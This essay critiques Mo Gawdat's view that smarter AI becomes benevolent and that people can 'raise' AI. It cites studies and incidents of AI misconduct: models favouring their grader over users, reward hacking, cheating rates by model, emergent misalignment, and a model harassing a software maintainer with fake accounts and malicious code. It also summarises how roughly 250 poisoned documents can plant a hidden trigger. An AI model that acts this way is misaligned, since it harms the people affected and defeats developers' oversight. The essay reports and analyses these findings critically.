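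The fifth premise has another problem. Gawdat imagines a general ordering an AI army to kill a million people, and the AI asking him why he is so stupid. A general whose AI refused orders would probably look for one that obeyed, and finding one would give him an advantage in the arms race that Gawdat blames for the handover. Gawdat partly recognizes this. He said on Digital Disruption that he worries capitalists will hear him and "change the tactics", but he claimed, without explaining why, that the result is inevitable even if they do.

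### What current models show

If more intelligence brings more concern for people, there should be some sign of it as models improve. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and none of it is about superintelligence.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader would reward. This counts against the idea that models naturally come to care about people through training, because here training taught them to satisfy the grader. But the study covered a single run and relied on planted beliefs, and it doesn't show what happens when developers add safety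 training.

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether a model that knows an action is harmful will avoid it. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running with its cyber safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often, though when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. So a model can be intelligent enough to recognise harm and still cause it. That doesn't mean it wanted to hurt anyone, and people often do the same. Newer Claude models attacked less, but this may not support Gawdat's view, because they also said more often that they were being tested.

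The best evidence for his view may be the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), in which the security start-up Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%. Some of the most capable models had the lowest rates, as he would predict. But the models were also trained differently, so their lower rates may come from training rather than intelligence. A model could also avoid cheating on a task without caring about people.

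### Can people raise AI?

Raising AI could work even if the argument from intelligence fails. If values don't come from intelligence, they could still come from people, as Gawdat says they do.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and training adjusts it to improve its predictions. It learns facts, grammar, and how people and fictional robots tend to behave. Developers then show it examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, a person, another model or an automatic test scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

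Gawdat told Digital Disruption that AI learns from its "adopted parents", the people whose words are in its training data, and not from the companies that made it. Recent experiments support part of this. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained fairly small models on different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about AI behaving badly made the models behave worse, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

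Hu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained a model on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's Claude cheats to get rewards, without demonstrating how. The model became more flattering and sometimes cheated on coding tasks, though ordinary training afterward removed the worst of this behavior.

Even the apparent motive behind a training example can matter. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. Gawdat makes a similar point about children, who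 notice why their parents do things as well as what they do.

But in all three experiments the researchers chose the texts. The documents that helped in *Alignment Pretraining* described AI behaving well, rather than people being polite to each other. So a good novel about a trustworthy robot might do more than many people thanking Siri, as Gawdat does. The frightening half of *Scary Smart* might even do some harm if developers train on it. *Alive*, which Gawdat has been publishing on Substack partly so that other models can learn from it, may do more good.

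His claim that only users influence an AI after its release is less convincing. In 2022 he told Walker & Dunlop that developers, owners and regulators have no influence by then, and that "the only influence on it is the data that you give". But developers can still retrain a model or withdraw it, as Microsoft withdrew Tay. A chatbot's underlying model also doesn't change while someone talks to it, and the conversation can affect later versions only if the developer decides to train on it.

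Gawdat's claim fits social media better, because a feed responds to every click. He told Walker & Dunlop that he once liked an Instagram video of a girl playing the guitar solo from "Hotel California". The app then showed him three men playing rock music, and he swiped them away because he didn't like the songs or the playing. By the next morning his feed was full of girls playing music. His responses had influenced the app, but in a way that misrepresented his taste.

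Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for a new version of GPT-4o, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said that those ratings had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users' preference for flattery influenced the model only because OpenAI chose to reward what users liked.

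Gawdat told Walker & Dunlop that if just 2% of people behaved well online, they could "put doubt in the minds of the machines". A small amount of text can sometimes have a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden flaw in models of very different sizes with about 250 documents. But each document linked the same rare phrase to the same response, and nothing else in the data contradicted it. Ordinary good manners are scattered among billions of other examples, and developers can filter them out or outweigh them, so one person's politeness to a chatbot probably makes no measurable difference.

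In the piece for his publisher, he makes a more promising suggestion, asking people to boycott harmful uses of AI and to praise and pay for good ones, so that developers have a reason to build more of them. That puts pressure on the people who choose the data and the rewards. But it needs many people to take part, and he admits that his own efforts make no difference to the bigger picture because so few do. He also doesn't always set the machines a good example. When an advert keeps coming back, he lets it run to use up the advertiser's budget and confuse the AI.

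## Where his guests, hosts and reviewers agreed or disagreed

Few of Gawdat's interviewers set out to argue with him about AI. The closest thing to a debate was a June episode of Moonshots (2025), for which Peter Diamandis brought in the writer Steven Kotler to say that AI was overhyped. But Gawdat began by supporting Kotler, and Kotler soon said they agreed completely. They do differ on some things, as do Gawdat and his other guests, though the differences are often clearer in what those guests have said and done elsewhere.

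### Does AI just reflect people?

Gawdat thinks AI starts out reflecting people and then develops aims of its own, as a child does. He cares a lot about people's intentions because he thinks it picks up their motives as well as their actions.

Christopher Nguyen, his *Slo Mo* guest in April 2022, puts impact before intention. Nguyen helped build the first flash memory transistors at Intel and was the first engineering director of Google Apps. His company, Aitomatic, works on AI for industrial systems where lives are at stake, so his priority makes sense. If an AI lets a boiler overheat, people nearby can be hurt even if the designers meant well. His view and Gawdat's are compatible up to a point, since good motives in the training data might produce a better model, but someone still has to test what the model does.

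Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's machine learning ethics team, META, was a guest in June 2024. In the episode, *AI Ethics Expert*, she and Gawdat discussed whether AI reflects society and whether it is more intelligent than people. But they spent about 19 of the 52 minutes on AI's errors and whether to believe its answers, subjects he usually passes over quickly.

Elsewhere Chowdhury talks about "moral outsourcing", which Lenovo's *Life with Machines Ep. #9* explains as blaming AI instead of its creators. In a 2018 talk she pointed out that nobody says "my racist toaster", yet people talk about AI that way. Gawdat's comparisons encourage this habit because they leave little responsibility with the company that built the AI. Comparing AI to a mirror makes its faults society's, and comparing it to a child implies that it will eventually answer for itself.

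Twitter's photo-cropping tool shows why this matters. It predicted where people would look first in a picture, based on records of human eye movements. In 2020 users noticed that it seemed to favour white faces. Twitter tested it and reported in 2021 that it favoured white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. Nobody had intended this, and the tool had learned from people, much as Gawdat would expect. But Twitter responded by largely dropping the tool rather than by asking people to look at photos more fairly.

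### Who has to act?

In the publisher's description of *Scary Smart*, Gawdat tells the reader that "you are the only one that can fix it". The cropping case partly supports him, because users spotted the problem, but only the company could measure it properly and remove the tool.

Chowdhury's work has mostly been about companies, and her experience at Twitter also shows the limits of leaving ethics to an in-house team. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and got rid of her team within days. She later ran Humane Intelligence, which builds tools for exposing bias in AI systems. In the *What Pop Culture Gets Wrong* episode of There Has to Be a Better Way?, recorded after she had testified to Congress, she talked about the need for a wider system of AI governance.

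Kotler told a story on Moonshots that supports her case. He and Diamandis had heard the chief science officer of a big AI company, a man in his early thirties, lose patience with an audience's questions about danger. "You have to trust us," the man said, and the room froze. Kotler said the man was probably far smarter than he was, but he was still suspicious of the man's ability to steer. An outside audit doesn't settle every question about a model, but it gives people evidence besides a scientist's word.

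By then Gawdat was asking more of governments and investors himself. He wanted governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its design alone. He said that asking them to control the design was like asking for a hammer that can drive nails but can't hit anyone on the head, which even a hammer maker can't produce. He asked investors and business people not to fund, promote or use any AI they wouldn't want used on their own son or daughter.

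His rule for investors is simple and would exclude much of what he complains about. The hammer comparison is weaker, because a hammer maker has no control after the sale, while a company running a chatbot can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the product. Rules about use also come too late for some harms, especially if the person responsible is anonymous or in another country.

### Can the United States and China cooperate?

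In April 2025, Gawdat told Tom Bilyeu that the two countries should cooperate. The notes to part two of their Impact Theory interview describe a looming cold war, a technological arms race and Gawdat's view that AI could be a tool for global harmony.

Scott Galloway, a business professor who hosts the Prof G podcast, pressed Gawdat on the practical side of AI cooperation. According to VoiceRank's list of questions, he asked whether an AI treaty with China was realistic and how to weigh worries about algorithmic control against the risk that more malicious groups would gain an advantage. He also asked whether it had been a mistake to keep the most advanced chips from China, and whether the US and China could lead an organisation that made AI more transparent and secure.

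Nobody on Moonshots argued the other side. Diamandis called both countries rational actors and said he was more afraid of people who want to cause as much destruction as possible. But in a prisoner's dilemma, acting rationally is what leads both sides to a worse outcome, so the countries' rationality doesn't solve the problem.

Kotler said the solution was already known and called it "tit for tat". In that strategy, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. It can work well when the same two players meet repeatedly, because a player who cheats loses the other's cooperation in the next round. But each side has to see what the other did, and a secret training run is hard to detect. The strategy also works only if future rounds matter. A country that believes winning the race to superintelligence would end the contest for good has little reason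 to worry about retaliation.

Kotler also took the release of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, as a clear message that China wanted to cooperate, though he admitted that many people disagree. The release shared useful technology with everyone, including American companies. But giving a model away can also be a way to win users from a rival, and the release didn't commit China to slowing down or letting anyone inspect its work.

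Gawdat himself expected people to learn about AI's dangers from a disaster. He predicted a "drastic event" by mid-2028, which might be anything from a hacked bank or power grid to a war that kills millions. He said the headlines would last about 12 days, but decision makers would privately recognize the danger. Diamandis reported a similar view from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who thinks it may take a disaster like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island to make people recognize it.

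Chernobyl is a precedent for this. Five months after the accident, countries adopted a convention that required them to warn each other of nuclear accidents. That was useful, but a much smaller step than an agreement to stop competing. An AI accident might also be harder to trace than a burning reactor, and rivals who suspected each other of causing it could end up trusting each other less.

### How much optimism is justified?

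Diamandis is more optimistic than Gawdat and rarely challenges him. According to the summary of their 2023 conversation in *AI Expert’s Urgent Wake-Up Call*, Diamandis's optimism may have made him push back less. In 2025 Diamandis asked whether humanity could survive without a digital superintelligence, and said he was looking forward to a benevolent one stabilising the world.

Kotler had three objections to the excitement about AI. He said AI's writing was so bad that he couldn't get past the second sentence with his editor, although he hadn't noticed the faults himself. He had heard the same kind of claims about blockchain and the metaverse, and everybody he saw talking about AI on stage was making a living from it.

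Gawdat agreed with Kotler about AI's writing. He said his AI co-author, Trixie, writes "so badly" without him that it is almost shameful, but that together they write well. He thought Kotler was judging AI by its current abilities and not by where it was heading, and pointed to models that improve their own work, learn from machine-made data and need less computing power. METR's November 2026 estimate suggests that Gawdat was more right than Kotler about the pace of progress. Kotler's complaint about the gap between the claims made for AI and people's ordinary experience of it held up better, and Gawdat made much the same complaint in Barcelona 15 months later.

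Kotler's point about money applies to Gawdat, and to some extent to Kotler, who runs an organisation that studies and teaches flow. His alternative to relying on AI is "group flow", a state in which many minds work together unusually well. He said flow raises a person's productivity by 500%, a claim at least as bold as many about AI.

The sharpest disagreement came near the end, when Kotler told the other two that wanting to "invent a code god to save you from yourselves" was maybe the craziest thing he had heard since the scientist who asked for trust. He thought people would surprise themselves by learning to cooperate. Gawdat replied that cooperation was definitely the answer, although he had just said that AI would take over in 12 to 15 years. He may want both, with cooperation first and AI as the backstop, but they call for different preparations, because relying on AI for rescue means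 giving up the control over it that people who expect to cooperate will want to keep.

Earlier, Kotler had offered some support for Gawdat's argument that intelligence leads to benevolence. He cited the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes brains as prediction machines that try to reduce uncertainty, and suggested that life evolves towards wisdom. Diamandis added that AI would become wise by simulating a billion possible futures and picking the best. Neither idea establishes what counts as "best". A rattlesnake, one of Kotler's own examples, may get wiser with age without becoming more benevolent towards the mice it eats.

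Gawdat welcomed the idea of artificial wisdom. He said intelligence can be used for good or evil, while wisdom is generally used for good. The distinction is sensible, but it counts against his usual argument. If intelligence alone could "kill all of us", as he said in the same reply, then making AI more intelligent isn't enough, and someone has to explain where the wisdom will come from.

Gawdat was also less confident about AI than he often sounds. He said it might turn on us if we become "really annoying", for instance if workers who had lost their jobs started treating it as the enemy. He said nobody has a technical answer to the existential risk, so people might as well concentrate on the immediate dangers. When Kotler asked whether the others would move to a planet where AI was developing at a tenth of the speed, Gawdat said he would go back to 2016 that day. Diamandis called the idea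 a fantasy.

Galloway asked whether it was optimistic to believe that AI would help society and not just a few people, and whether the wealth gap gives those at the top a reason to widen it. Gawdat shares that worry about the near term, but the two could still disagree about whether superintelligence would solve the problem.

Kevin Kelly, the co-founder of *Wired*, is a different kind of optimist. He and Gawdat didn't argue about AI on *Slo Mo*, but in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly had rejected an assumption behind Gawdat's forecasts. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes no sense to rank all minds on a single scale. That is a good objection to "a billion times smarter", but it is less reassuring about jobs or power, because AI could be better than people at most things that matter without being better at everything.

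At the other extreme, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. He and Gawdat both appear in Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guests Mo Gawdat, Roman Yampolskiy, and Malcolm Gladwell Discuss*, but it is a compilation, not a debate between them. Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99 point something per cent, and says he has to add another nine whenever he meets someone who expects doom for independent reasons.

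A second route to disaster can raise an already high probability of doom. If one route has a 99% chance of happening and an independent one has a 90% chance, humanity has a 0.1% chance (1% of 10%) of avoiding both, so the probability of doom rises to 99.9%. But most of these arguments share assumptions, such as that superintelligence is coming soon and that nobody will be able to control it. If one of those is wrong, several of the routes are ruled out together. Gawdat's confidence in a good ending has a similar weakness, because his reasons for hope also depend on one another.

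### *Chasing Utopia*

*Chasing Utopia* opened in selected UK cinemas on 15 May 2026. Alex Holmes and Lina Zilinskaite directed the 83-minute documentary, which follows Gawdat to Shanghai, Bhutan, New York, Toronto and London. In Barcelona that September, Gawdat still spoke of the film as forthcoming, presumably meaning a later release online or in other countries.

The film's publicity makes its cast sound larger than it probably is. Coyote PR's *AI Doc “Chasing Utopia”is hitting UK cinemas this May* says Gawdat "engages with" the company bosses Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Fei-Fei Li. Gawdat said on Moonshots that he had hosted Hinton for the film, and Watch That Show's *Chasing Utopia* also lists Bengio, Tegmark and the philosopher David Chalmers in the cast. But Hoad (2026) wrote in *Chasing Utopia review*,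 for *The Guardian*, that the film doesn't interview the "tech bros". The glimpses of Altman and Mark Zuckerberg that he mentions are therefore probably existing footage, and the same is likely true of Musk.

Gawdat says he and Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, discussed why AI models can share what they learn so much faster than people can. Copies of one model can each learn something different, then combine it in seconds by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned. Gawdat may take weeks to work out an idea, and then needs an hour to explain it to one person.

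Gawdat and Hinton disagree about how worried to be. GZERO World's *The Human Cost of AI* (2025) presents Hinton as warning that AI could eventually wipe out humanity. Gawdat told Moonshots that this was very unlikely.

Gawdat usually compares people to parents and AI to their child, whereas Hinton has compared AI to a mother and people to her baby. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He said the only good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, which works because evolution made the mother care.

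Hinton's version deals better with a machine that has surpassed us, because children grow up and some neglect even parents who behaved well. It also doesn't assume that kindness comes with intelligence, since someone has to build in the maternal instinct. But Hinton admitted he didn't know how to do that, while Gawdat at least proposes setting a good example. Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's framing at the same conference and said AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Her objection is fair, because even a loving mother makes the decisions for her baby.

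Gawdat ends up closer to Hinton than his Superman story suggests. In that story AI is the child, but on Moonshots he imagined AI taking over as the parent and telling people, "Okay, kids, enough stupidity."

### The reviews

Hoad found Gawdat "frustratingly less specific" about what an enlightened AI would look like than about what is going wrong. He called the idea of filling training data with examples of human kindness "almost laughably naive" and compared it to the ending of *Ghostbusters II*, where good feelings defeat evil slime. But he also wrote that if AI systems are going to be sentient for practical purposes, perhaps people do need to extend empathy to them. A Bhutanese lama in the film makes the related point that talk of "containing" AI and making it "serve" people carries over old habits of oppression.

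He is right that the remedy is vague. It leaves open who would choose the examples, how many a model would need and how anyone would know they had worked. "Naive" is a fair description of the hope that ordinary people's good manners will be enough, but the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments suggest it is too harsh if developers choose the texts.

Other critics were kinder to *Chasing Utopia*, according to the extracts on its Rotten Tomatoes page. Larushka Ivan-Zadeh gave it four stars in *The Times* and was glad that it ended hopefully, though she thought there was almost too much to process. Danny Leigh gave it three in the *Financial Times*, calling it modest and measured but a bit like a beginner's guide. According to AI Directory's summary of Leigh's review, Gawdat avoids an end-of-the-world tone.

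A columnist for The Spectator Australia took almost the opposite view of the film in *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), calling it a "shop window" for alarmist predictions, with images from a cheesy horror movie. He doubted that AGI was near and accused Gawdat of reinventing himself as the Al Gore of AI. He also argued that companies don't need more regulation to keep AI safe, because a rogue chatbot that escaped would destroy their businesses. But OpenAI has stayed in business even though its agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the column.

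The columnist wanted policy makers to worry instead about civil rights, especially where police and security services use AI, and he agreed that coders, lawyers and accountants should fear for their jobs. Gawdat has given both warnings for years, and according to Hoad's review, the film also covers mass surveillance and lost jobs.
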